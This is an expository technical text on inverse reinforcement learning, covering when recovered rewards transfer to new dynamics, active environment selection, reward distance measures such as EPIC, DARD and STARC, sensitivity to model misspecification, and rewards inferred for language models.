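Small errors in the matrix can change whether it meets the rank condition. When the analyst has estimated the transition probabilities, *Identifiability and generalizability* therefore requires the matrix to be further from losing rank than the estimation error could move it. This margin protects against wrongly concluding that the condition holds, but it doesn't show how accurate the recovered reward will be when the policies are estimates too.

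In the machine example, suppose the improvement rarely works, so that a good machine stays good only 1 percent of the time when the owner keeps it. The rank is still 3, but she would now keep a good machine with probability 0.8005 if replacing earns the same in both conditions, and 0.7998 if keeping earns the same in both. The analyst would need more than a million recorded decisions about good machines for this gap to be twice the standard error, compared with about 60 if the improvement always worked.

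Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case in which the recovered reward is the exact opposite of the true one. The expert earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other. Her actions have no effect on the next state in one environment and a tiny effect in the other, so she acts almost at random in both. Both records of her behaviour are therefore nearly consistent with a reward of −1 for the state where she actually earns 1. The rank condition holds however small the effect is. In a third environment, where actions do matter, an agent trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.8 in true reward, almost five periods' worth.

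The difference between the two environments' shaping terms matters in this example, not the large difference in how often the next state is the disliked one (75 percent of the time in one and about 25 percent in the other). The shaping terms for a given set of dynamics form a linear subspace of the space of all rewards, like a plane through the origin. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare these subspaces by their principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to higher dimensions. The smallest principal angle is always 0, because every such subspace contains the constant rewards. The second principal angle, θ₂, is the smallest angle after setting these aside, and it is above 0 exactly when the rank condition holds. It is about 19 degrees for the old and improved machines, but only 0.14 degrees if the improvement works 1 percent of the time.

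The angle matters because each record confines the true reward to a strip around one subspace. The overlap of two strips is small if they cross at a wide angle, but long if they are nearly parallel, in which case a reward far from the true one can lie in both.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this geometry to prove a guarantee for two experts. Suppose each expert loses at most ε̂ under the recovered reward, compared with the best policy in her environment. An agent trained on that reward then loses at most

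ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

under the true reward, for *any* dynamics with the same states and actions. The theorem assumes that the experts share a reward from a bounded set and are soft-optimal (or follow a similar rule that gives every action some probability). It also assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency, which the analyst can arrange by starting some runs in each state. The constants η and σ depend on the temperature, the discount factor and the size of the problem.

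For the machine, 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is about 36 with the full improvement and 670,000 with the one that rarely works. The constants can be even larger. With the usual entropy bonus, they include a factor of exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest possible reward. For R = τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. The formula is useful for comparing pairs of environments, but not for deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

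They have a separate theorem for a single expert. With one expert, no reward can be guaranteed to transfer perfectly, even to slightly different dynamics, unless the analyst restricts its form. But a small change in dynamics can cause only a limited loss. Under the same assumptions about the expert, the loss in an environment P is at most

2 max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max} / η,

where D is the greatest distance between two permitted rewards and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the expert's dynamics and P. More data reduces ε̂ but not the term with D, which reflects the part of the reward that the expert's behaviour leaves open.

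Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound sin θ_max by a multiple of the spectral norm of the difference between the two transition tables. In a problem the size of the sepsis simulator, with 128 states, eight actions and γ = 0.95, that multiple is 76, so the bound is informative only if the norm is below about 0.013.

They tested the theorem for two experts on a windy grid. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the wind took effect with a probability between 0.01 and 1. To learn a common reward, their algorithm repeatedly trains an agent in each environment and raises the reward wherever the experts went more often than the agents. When the wind took effect more often, the second principal angle was larger, the learned reward was more accurate, and it transferred better, both to a south wind and to a windless grid with the controls switched round. They learned each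 reward from between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations per expert, far more than a person could provide.

### Choosing where the expert will act

Since demonstrations take effort to collect, a learner who can change the environment should choose changes that reveal a lot about the reward. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the learner picks an environment, watches the expert there, updates its beliefs about the reward, and repeats. To pick, it finds the policy for each candidate environment that does best on average over the rewards it still considers possible. It then computes that policy's expected regret relative to the best policy if the reward were known, and chooses the environment where this regret is highest.

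Kleine Buening and colleagues give a small example in their 2024 conference slides. The learner assigns probability 0.7 to one reward and 0.3 to another, with γ = 0.9. In one maze, the policy based on its best guess collects the full value under either reward, so the regret is 0. In another, that policy misses the goal if the less likely reward is true, whereas an agent that knew the true reward would reach the goal for a discounted value of 0.9¹². The regret there is 0.3 × 0.9¹² = 0.085 (the slides give 0.06), so the learner chooses the second maze for a demonstration.

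If the highest regret falls to zero, the average of the remaining rewards produces optimal behaviour in every available environment. The learner can then stop, even if it can't tell those rewards apart.

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state. Under that assumption, a large enough record from one environment would often identify the reward without other dynamics. The new environments in their experiments therefore mainly help by leading the expert to places she would otherwise never go. In a maze with three goals, she walks to the nearest one, so repeated demonstrations reveal nothing about the others. By placing obstacles, the learner found all three goals from two demonstrations in each of three mazes. Three randomly generated mazes were not enough, and neither were repeated demonstrations in one maze.

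For robots, the researchers extended AIRL by learning one state reward for all environments and a separate shaping function for each. They created 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 for testing by adding walls to a maze or changing gravity and the robots' bodies. Every method received 50 demonstrations. The table gives scores in the test environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

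| Method | Maze | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| AIRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Using several environments clearly helped on the three robots. Choosing them by regret helped in the maze and on the swimmer, but random choice did slightly better on the hopper and the half-cheetah, though the difference was smaller than the noise in the results. Cloning did best by a wide margin on the swimmer, because the same movements worked in all the altered environments. If good behaviour barely depends on the dynamics, inferring a reward only adds a source of error.

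### Selecting environments by information

Members of both teams worked together on *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which replaces regret with a measure of information and proves how fast the transfer error falls. In each of n rounds, the learner chooses one environment from a fixed set and receives m demonstrations. The researchers assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with bounded weights, and that the expert is soft-optimal with a known temperature. Unlike Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, they don't need every policy to visit every state.

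A change in the reward is visible in an environment if it changes the expert's behaviour there. Shaping terms are invisible, as are changes to the reward in states the expert can't reach. The remaining directions form the environment's *identifiable subspace*, and combining the subspaces of all the available environments gives everything the learner could find out about the reward. For the two-state machine, the subspace has two dimensions before the improvement. Combining it with the improved machine's subspace gives three dimensions, which determine the reward up to an added constant.

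Directions within the subspace can differ greatly in how visible they are in the expert's behaviour. The researchers measure this visibility by the curvature of the expert's optimal value, which is high in directions where a small change in reward changes her behaviour a lot. Each demonstration gives the learner more information about the directions visible in that environment.

The *information gain* of an environment is the largest value, over all directions, of the information it would add divided by the information already collected in that direction. Suppose the learner has 100 units of information about one direction and 2 about another. An environment that adds 5 units in the first direction has a gain of 0.05, while one that adds 1 unit in the second has a gain of 0.5. The learner should choose the environment with the gain of 0.5. The same ratio limits how badly the current reward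 can perform in each environment, so the guarantee is weakest in the environment with the highest gain.

This rule is circular because the visibility of a direction depends on the expert's behaviour, which depends on the reward the learner is trying to find. The method therefore starts with a warm-up, in which the learner uses each environment in turn until its estimate of the reward is good enough to compute the gains. The length needed also depends on the unknown reward, so the researchers set it to a third of the budget in the experiments.

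After the warm-up, the error in the worst available environment falls roughly in proportion to

d⋆d_U / (nm),

ignoring logarithms. Here d_U is the dimension of the combined identifiable subspace, and d⋆ also accounts for how noisy the demonstrations are. The guarantee requires that the warm-up takes at most half the budget and that m is not too large. The error falls as 1/n and not as the usual 1/√n because it is a loss of value. Near the optimum, halving the error in the reward cuts the loss to a quarter.

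The number of available environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. If the learner keeps cycling through the environments, the number of environments replaces d_U in the researchers' guarantee, so choosing actively has a provable advantage only if there are more environments than identifiable dimensions. In an environment outside the set, any direction that matters there but is invisible in all the available environments adds error that more demonstrations can't reduce.

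### Up to five times fewer demonstrations

The researchers tested the method on randomly generated problems with 20 states, five actions and ten available environments. After 100 demonstrations, they trained agents on the recovered rewards in 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training set. In the even sets, all the environments differed to a similar degree, while in the uneven sets, some were near-duplicates and others were unlike the rest.

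| Method | Even sets | Uneven sets |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Information gain, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' regret rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Careful selection matters most in the uneven sets, where taking turns wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. The theorem doesn't predict this advantage, because ten environments are probably far fewer than the identifiable dimensions of a problem this size. The last two rows show that a reward learned in one environment, with its ambiguity unresolved, transferred worse than a policy cloned without learning a reward.

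The claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from a test with 100 random mazes. Choosing by information gain needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same worst-case loss that taking turns reached with 100. But the guarantees don't cover the version that did this, which had no warm-up. The version with a warm-up needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with it. The researchers conclude that their warm-up is longer than necessary, which seems right, but so far the fivefold reduction has only been shown experimentally, in one kind of small maze.

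The learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. A soft-optimal expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares she can reach are worth the same to her, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable mazes yield no information. This inference depends heavily on the softmax model. A person in an unsolvable maze might search systematically or give up, and neither would mean that she preferred some squares to others.

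### An expert who changes with the environment

All these methods assume that the expert has the same reward in every environment, knows how each environment works and is equally competent in all of them. The simulated experts are built to meet these conditions, but people may not meet them. The machine shows how violating each condition would affect the result.

Suppose the owner never notices the improvement and still keeps a good machine 80 percent of the time and a worn one half the time. An analyst who thinks the owner knows about it will find that the owner's log odds haven't changed and conclude that a good machine is worth no more to the owner than a worn one. The recovered reward is then log π, as if the owner cared only about the present. The check described earlier doesn't catch the mistake, because an owner with this reward would also keep a worn machine half the time.

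In any pair of environments, if the expert's policy doesn't change, log π explains both records, and if the rank condition holds, it is the only reward that does, up to a constant. An analyst would believe she had found a reward that transfers to any dynamics, when she had only cloned the old policy. If the owner adapts partially, keeping a good machine between 80 and 86.3 percent of the time, the analyst will underestimate how much the owner values a good machine.

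Unequal competence can reverse the result. Suppose the owner understands the improvement but is less used to the new machine, so her temperature rises from 1 to 2. She now keeps a good machine 72 percent of the time. An analyst who assumes a temperature of 1 will infer that a worn machine is worth 0.93 *more* to her than a good one. This time the check would reveal a problem given enough data, because the inferred reward predicts that she keeps a worn machine 56 percent of the time, but she keeps it only 48 percent of the time.

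Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that their results still hold for imperfect experts, with an additional error term. The work on active IRL makes the same claim for a wrong temperature. In that work, the extra error is proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour, so it is small for small mistakes, but collecting more demonstrations of the same behaviour doesn't remove it.

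The reward itself may also change. If the improved machine is noisier or costs more to run, the reward for keeping it is lower. In an environment with n states and k actions, two records provide 2n(k − 1) numbers, which the analyst must explain using a reward with nk − 1 free numbers. That leaves n(k − 2) + 1 numbers as checks. More actions therefore make a changed reward easier to detect, but some changes pass every check. For example, when the machine is improved, the owner's reward might change from one that sets replacing to 0 to one that sets keeping to 0. The new reward explains both records perfectly, so the analyst would conclude that she had it all along.

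Experts who meet all three conditions are hard to find. Two people who have each worked in one place for decades, as Zurcher had, probably know their own environments well, but they may want different things. *Identifiability and generalizability* suggests watching one expert as her environment changes over time. Her reward is then more likely to stay the same, but she needs time to learn the new dynamics, and the analyst has to decide when she has learned them.

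Choosing environments by how informative they are makes this harder. In the uneven sets, the active method often selected the environment least like the others. A human expert would probably also know that environment least well.

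## Measuring whether two rewards are close enough to swap

In most of the experiments so far, researchers judged a learned reward by training an agent on it and scoring that agent with the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a good reward can score badly under this test because the training algorithm failed, and that a bad one can score well. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, and the learned reward also ranks A first but puts C above B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if something blocks the way to A, it goes to C, the user's last choice. Comparing the two rewards directly would reveal the mistake without training an agent.

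### Why raw differences mislead

The Euclidean distance between two rewards, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences, doesn't show whether they rank policies in the same order. The machine owner's two rewards, one of which sets replacing to 0 and the other keeping, are 2.23 apart, which is more than the largest single entry in either, yet they rank all policies for the old machine in the same order. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the opposite problem. Scaling the same reward once by a tiny positive number and once by the negative of that number gives two rewards that are almost identical entry by entry but rank policies in opposite orders.

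A useful distance therefore has to ignore shaping and scale, which standardising removes before anything is measured.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues call their distance EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It applies to rewards r(s,a,s′) that may also depend on the next state s′. The first step puts each reward into the canonical form

C(r)(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + E[γ r(s′,A,S′) − r(s,A,S′) − γ r(S,A,S′)],

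where S and S′ are two states and A an action, all drawn at random and independently. If r contains a shaping term c(s) − γc(s′), the average reward for leaving s also contains c(s), so subtracting that average removes it. Adding γ times the average reward for leaving s′ removes −γc(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes what is left over as a constant.

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Scaling a reward or shifting it by a constant doesn't change the correlation, so EPIC is unaffected by scaling, shifting and shaping, the three changes that *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists as preserving the optimal policy.

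The canonical form contains no transition probabilities, so EPIC can detect differences that matter only under other dynamics. In one of Gleave and colleagues' grid worlds, two rewards favour the same path along a cliff when every move succeeds, but one of them favours a safer path if the agent sometimes slips. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, although training agents in the world without slipping would suggest they are equivalent.

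Gleave and colleagues also prove a regret bound. Suppose an agent follows the best policy for reward B when it should have followed the best policy for reward A. Measured by A, it loses at most

16K‖A‖D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖A‖ is the size of reward A. K is the largest ratio of how often a transition occurs under either policy to how often it occurs in the coverage distribution. The dynamics enter only through K, so the bound holds in any environment whose transitions the coverage distribution includes. It is very loose, though. For the two-state machine with uniform coverage, K can be as high as 8, which makes the factor 16K/(1 − γ) equal to 256.

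No positive lower bound on regret can hold in every environment. If the agent's actions don't affect the next state and the reward depends only on states, every policy earns the same return, so swapping even opposite rewards causes no regret.

### Does the distance predict performance?

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on the maze Fu and colleagues used for AIRL, where the wall moves between training and testing. They learned four rewards and designed a fifth, called Mirage, to make the metric give a misleading result. Mirage equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under two coverage distributions, one from random moves and the other from a mixture of random and expert moves, followed by the true score of an agent trained on that reward.

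| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, mixture | Original maze | Shifted maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons of runs | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

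Small distances went with good scores in both mazes, except for Mirage under random coverage. But the learned rewards split clearly into two good and two bad, so the test shows only that EPIC can distinguish good rewards from bad ones. It doesn't show that EPIC can rank rewards of similar quality.

Random moves rarely reach the remote spot, so under random coverage Mirage looks better than any learned reward. Under the expert's moves alone, its distance is 0.00005. Only the mixture visits the spot often enough to reveal the problem with Mirage. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions and note that any method that treats the reward as a black box can evaluate it only where it has been tested.

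The AIRL results also cast doubt on an earlier success. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the state-only reward worked almost as well in the shifted maze as the true reward. In this test, the state-only reward failed even in the maze where AIRL had learned it, although the policy trained alongside it scored −5.4. The reward seems to have been reasonable only along the paths that policy took, so it was little help to an agent starting from scratch.

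### Keeping to transitions that can happen

EPIC's canonical form pairs states at random, so it evaluates the reward on transitions that may be physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. No training data resemble such a move, so the learned reward for it is likely to be arbitrary.

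Their distance, DARD, keeps the correlation step but draws next states from a model of the dynamics:

C(r)(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + E[γ r(s′,A,S″) − r(s,A,S′) − γ r(S′,A,S″)],

where S′ follows s and S″ follows s′. Shaping still cancels. Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on an agent that avoids bouncing balls and on a simulated robot arm. The table shows distances from the true reward, with coverage from random moves, and the true return of an agent trained on each reward.

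| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Arm: EPIC | Arm: DARD | Arm: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons of runs | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

On the ball task, the reward fitted to labels trained agents perfectly well, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was almost as large as an unrelated reward's. When Wulfe and colleagues also trained this reward on impossible transitions, its EPIC distance fell to 0.01, which supports their explanation. On the arm task, DARD ranked the two learned rewards correctly, whereas EPIC reversed them. But their DARD distances differed by only about 0.01, while the agents' returns differed by a factor of 2.5, so the size of a DARD distance is hard to interpret.

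DARD assumes the dynamics will stay much the same after deployment. Wulfe and colleagues found that it works poorly when nearby transitions all have almost the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny steps towards a goal. Noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison. Skalse and colleagues add that DARD has no proven regret bound. Its last term can still pair states that never follow each other, so two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions may be a positive distance apart.

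### STARC and its two bounds

STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances that ignore exactly the differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies in a given environment. Besides shaping and scale, these include redistribution, which changes the rewards for individual next states but keeps their expected value for each state and action. For example, if keeping a machine leads to wear half the time, a reward of 2 when it wears out and 0 when it doesn't is equivalent to a reward of 1 in both cases.

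A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Choose any fixed policy π and compute its value V in each state under the reward. Replace the reward by its canonical form, r(s,a) − V(s) + γPV(s,a), where r(s,a) is the expected reward over next states.
2. Divide the result by its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The canonical form in the first step is one of several that Skalse and colleagues allow. It averages zero under π in every state, so it is also the normalised reward for μ = π and g = 0.

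Two rewards are at distance zero if and only if they rank all policies in the same order. For rewards that are not equivalent, Skalse and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. Let J₁(π) be the value of π under the first reward, and let the range be the highest J₁ minus the lowest. If the second reward prefers π₂ to π₁, or is indifferent, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × range × distance.

There is also always such a pair of policies with a loss of at least L × range × distance. The positive constants U and L depend on the environment and the chosen distance but not on the two rewards. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

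EPIC's bound differs because it bounds the loss relative to the size of the reward. A reward can have large entries even when every policy earns nearly the same total, so a loss that is small relative to the entries can still be most of the possible gain. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no bound relative to the range of totals that policies can earn.

The STARC paper argues that no other distance could be much better than STARC, because any distance that gives both upper and lower bounds on regret agrees with it up to constant factors. But constant factors matter in practice. In a test with 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance using the same kind of norm. Changing the norm raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while another choice of norm reduced EPIC's to 0.052.

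Estimating the distance from samples is also difficult. On a simulated robot arm, the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it should be 0, but the estimate was 0.90, where the maximum is 2. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise, which accumulates because the calculation sums absolute values. The estimates still put five hand-written rewards in the expected order. An analyst could use them to choose the better of two learned rewards, but could hardly use them to show that either was close to the true reward.

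### The machine's two rewards

The owner's two rewards show what a distance of zero means. Suppose the policy π keeps or replaces the machine with equal probability. Under the reward that sets replacing to 0, π is worth 1.498 from a good machine and 0.805 from a worn one, so keeping a good machine has the canonical reward 1.844 − 1.498 + 0.5 × 0.805 = 0.749. Under the reward that sets keeping to 0, π is worth −0.805 from a good machine and −0.112 from a worn one, so keeping a good machine has the same canonical reward, 0 + 0.805 − 0.5 × 0.112 = 0.749. The table gives all the entries, before and after the improvement that lets a good machine stay good when the owner keeps it.

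| | Keep, good | Replace, good | Keep, worn | Replace, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine, either reward | 0.749 | −0.749 | 0.056 | −0.056 |
| Improved, replacing worth 0 | 0.922 | −0.922 | −0.002 | 0.002 |
| Improved, keeping worth 0 | 0.576 | −0.576 | 0.114 | −0.114 |

The STARC distance between the two rewards is exactly zero for the old machine and 0.20 for the improved one. For the improved machine, one reward predicts that the owner will keep a good machine 86 percent of the time, and the other predicts 76 percent.

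The two rewards also rank some policies differently. For example, one owner might always keep her machine, while another always replaces a worn machine and keeps a good one nine times out of ten. If the improved machine is equally likely to be good or worn at the start, the second owner does better under the reward that sets replacing to 0, by 2.49 to 2.30. The first does better under the reward that sets keeping to 0, by 0 to −0.06. Keeping a good machine and replacing a worn one happens to be the best policy under both, so someone who only wanted that policy could still swap the rewards.

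A small STARC distance therefore guarantees that an agent loses little by choosing policies with one reward instead of the other, in the environment used to compute the distance. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing the distance under the new dynamics before transferring a reward to them.

Even in the same environment, two rewards at distance zero can predict different behaviour from a soft-optimal expert, because the distance ignores scale. Doubling the first reward keeps the distance at zero, but an owner with the doubled reward and the same temperature would keep a good machine 93 percent of the time instead of 80.

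The EPIC distance between the two rewards depends on the coverage distribution. It is also zero if the distribution contains only the four transitions possible with the old machine, equally weighted. With equal weight on all eight combinations of state, action and next state, it is 0.38, which shows that the rewards are not interchangeable under every dynamics.

But in real applications of IRL, the true reward is unknown, so an analyst can only measure distances between estimates. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping similar rewards learned by different methods and trusting larger groups more. This is reasonable protection against training failures, but not against a shared false normalisation, because two accurate methods that assume the same false anchor will produce the same wrong reward.

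### Matching a use to the ambiguity it tolerates

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether a data source is good enough for a given use. The data are sufficient if any two rewards that produce the same data, such as the same expert policy, also produce the same result in that use. The table applies this test to the behaviour of a soft-optimal expert with a known temperature, which determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution.

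| Use | Changes to the reward that do no harm | Is the expert's behaviour enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the best policy, same environment | Any that keep the same actions best | Yes |
| Predicting the same expert, same environment | Shaping, redistribution | Yes |
| Ranking all policies, same environment | Shaping, redistribution, positive scaling | Yes |
| Any of these under new dynamics | Fewer, depending on the change | Not in general |

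The behaviour of an expert who never errs is enough to find the best policy, but not to rank the others.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the dynamics change, a reward function can explain the expert's behaviour perfectly in the old environment and still have any expected reward in the new one, for each state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. In the old machine's records, for instance, a good machine never stays good after the owner keeps it. A reward of 1,000 for that event therefore fits the records as well as a reward of −1,000, but the event is routine with the improved machine.

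This result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward has the form r(s,a), redistribution is no longer possible and only the shaping is undetermined, which a normalisation can resolve. Assuming that rewards don't depend on the next state therefore matters as much for transfer as the normalisation. That assumption can be false, as it was for the outcome score in the sepsis simulator.

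### When the model of the expert is wrong

All of this assumes that the model correctly describes how the expert chooses. People depart from the usual models in known ways. For example, they seem to discount hyperbolically, meaning they are especially impatient about delays in the near future. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how much such departures matter. They call a model robust to an error if every reward that fits the behaviour under the wrong model is close to the true reward. The standard models are robust to some errors, but even a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong dynamics can lead to very large errors in the reward. The abstract of a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), reports the same sensitivity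 to small errors for IRL as a whole.

A small mistake in the discount factor or the dynamics can have such a large effect because of the form compatible rewards take. An analyst who assumes the discount factor γ̂ will accept any reward of the form log π + v − γ̂Pv. Under the true factor γ, only v − γPv is harmless shaping, so a term (γ − γ̂)Pv remains. Since v can be as large as we like, this term can outweigh log π however close γ̂ is to γ. Wrong dynamics P̂ leave the term γ(P − P̂)v, which can outweigh log π in the same way.

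This is a worst case over every reward that fits, but a normalisation excludes most of those rewards by fixing v. If replacing the machine really is worth 0 and the analyst knows it, the recovered reward for keeping it is off by 0.916 × (γ̂ − 0.5) in both conditions. Assuming γ̂ = 0.51 instead of 0.5 changes that reward by less than 0.01, so a small error in γ̂ is harmless here when the normalisation is correct.

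A large error in γ̂ still matters. With γ̂ = 0.9, the recovered rewards for keeping are 2.21 for a good machine and 0.82 for a worn one. An agent that used them with the true discount factor would never replace a worn machine, although under the true reward it should. If the machine is equally likely to start good or worn, the agent's policy falls short of the best one by 13 percent of the difference between the best and worst policies. Estimates from real data can also be sensitive, as were those for the sick workers in van der Laan and colleagues' study.

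Someone who only wants to imitate the owner can ignore the mistake. The recovered reward explains her policy under γ̂ by construction, so an agent that also plans with γ̂ reproduces her 80 and 50 percent exactly. Wrong dynamics also leave the imitation exact if the planner reuses them. A wrong temperature is a milder mistake, because it only rescales the reward when the anchor is zero, and predictions stay correct if the analyst keeps using the same temperature. Skalse and Abate point out that, in general, imitating an expert doesn't require the inferred preferences to be her real ones, but understanding her does.

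One remedy is to use a more realistic model of the expert. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues (2021) found in experiments that errors in the reward shrink as this model improves. Learning both the model and the reward from the same behaviour is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a preference for simple explanations always leaves some degenerate solutions. For example, an expert who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative.

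### Learning the horizon together with the reward

For imitation, a wrong discount factor can even be an advantage. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an expert who never errs and whose discount factor γ₀ is unknown. They find that learning with a smaller factor γ̂ often gives better policies, and gives them faster, when demonstrations are scarce. With N recorded state-action pairs, |S| states and rewards between 0 and R, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy loses at most

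2R/(1 − γ̂)² × √(log(|S||Π|/2δ) / 2N) + R(γ₀ − γ̂) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)),

where |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ̂. The first term is the error from limited data, which grows with γ̂. The second is the cost of planning over too short a horizon, which vanishes as γ̂ approaches γ₀. Some intermediate value balances them, and more data move it towards γ₀.

Xu and colleagues explain the first term partly by overfitting, since they find that more policies can be optimal when the horizon is longer. This finding seems to require some restriction on the reward. If the reward can take any value for each state and action, setting it to 1 for a policy's own actions and 0 for all others makes that policy optimal at every discount factor, so the number of policies that can be optimal doesn't depend on the horizon.

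The bound is also too loose for choosing γ̂. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.9, its second term alone is 90R, while no policy can earn more than 100R. Xu and colleagues therefore used cross-validation, which tests rewards learned with different discount factors on demonstrations held out from training. They added it to two standard IRL algorithms, and results on four tasks agreed with the theory.

Cross-validation finds the horizon that best predicts the expert's decisions, which may not be the one she uses. The log-policy reward fits a soft-optimal expert perfectly at every discount factor. So, as with Zurcher's patience, behaviour is evidence about the horizon only if the reward is restricted.

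## Rewards inferred from demonstrations for language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a decision problem. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. An answer ends when the model chooses to stop. Rewards are usually undiscounted (γ = 1). The dynamics are fully known and never change, unlike in a hospital.

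Imitation here means fine-tuning a model on example answers from people or from a stronger model. The standard method, supervised fine-tuning, is behaviour cloning, since it raises the probability of each example token given the text before it. Transfer means learning a reward from the examples and then using it on new prompts, with another base model, or to choose among candidate answers.

None of these uses changes the dynamics, so shaping does less harm than it did with the improved machine. New prompts raise a different problem, because a prompt is part of every state that follows it. Trips to new destinations use roads that earlier trips covered, but a new prompt leads only to states the demonstrations never reached. Normalisation can't supply rewards for those states, so the rewards have to come from the features or neural network used to compute them.

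### One offset per prompt

We first treat a whole answer y to a prompt x as a single action. Each prompt is then a state with no later states, so the one free number per state is a constant added to the reward of every answer to that prompt. This constant cancels when we rank answers to the same prompt, but not when we compare scores across prompts.

For example, a model gives a good answer to a harmless question 80 percent of the time and a dull one 20 percent of the time. To a hostile prompt, it gives one of two abusive replies, each half the time. The log-policy rewards are −0.22 for the good answer, −1.61 for the dull one and −0.69 for each abusive reply. The true rewards could be 1, −0.39 and −3, since these produce the same probabilities. An auditor who flagged every answer with a log-policy reward below −1 would flag the dull answer and pass both abusive replies. Subtracting each prompt's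 average score wouldn't help, because both prompts would then average zero even if the replies to the hostile one were much worse.

In practice, reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model π₀. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward is therefore β log(π/π₀) plus an offset, β log Z(x). The offset stays harmless if another base model replaces π₀, because it multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt by the same factor. Using log π alone as the reward would be a mistake, since log π includes log π₀ and would carry the old model's habits over to the new one.

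### Gains over supervised fine-tuning

Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted IQ-Learn to text. Their version minimises the average, over the example tokens, of

λ(log π(a|s) + v(s) − γv(s′))² − log π(a|s).

The last term is supervised fine-tuning. The expression in brackets is the formula for a compatible reward, so the first term is IQ-Learn's penalty on large rewards.

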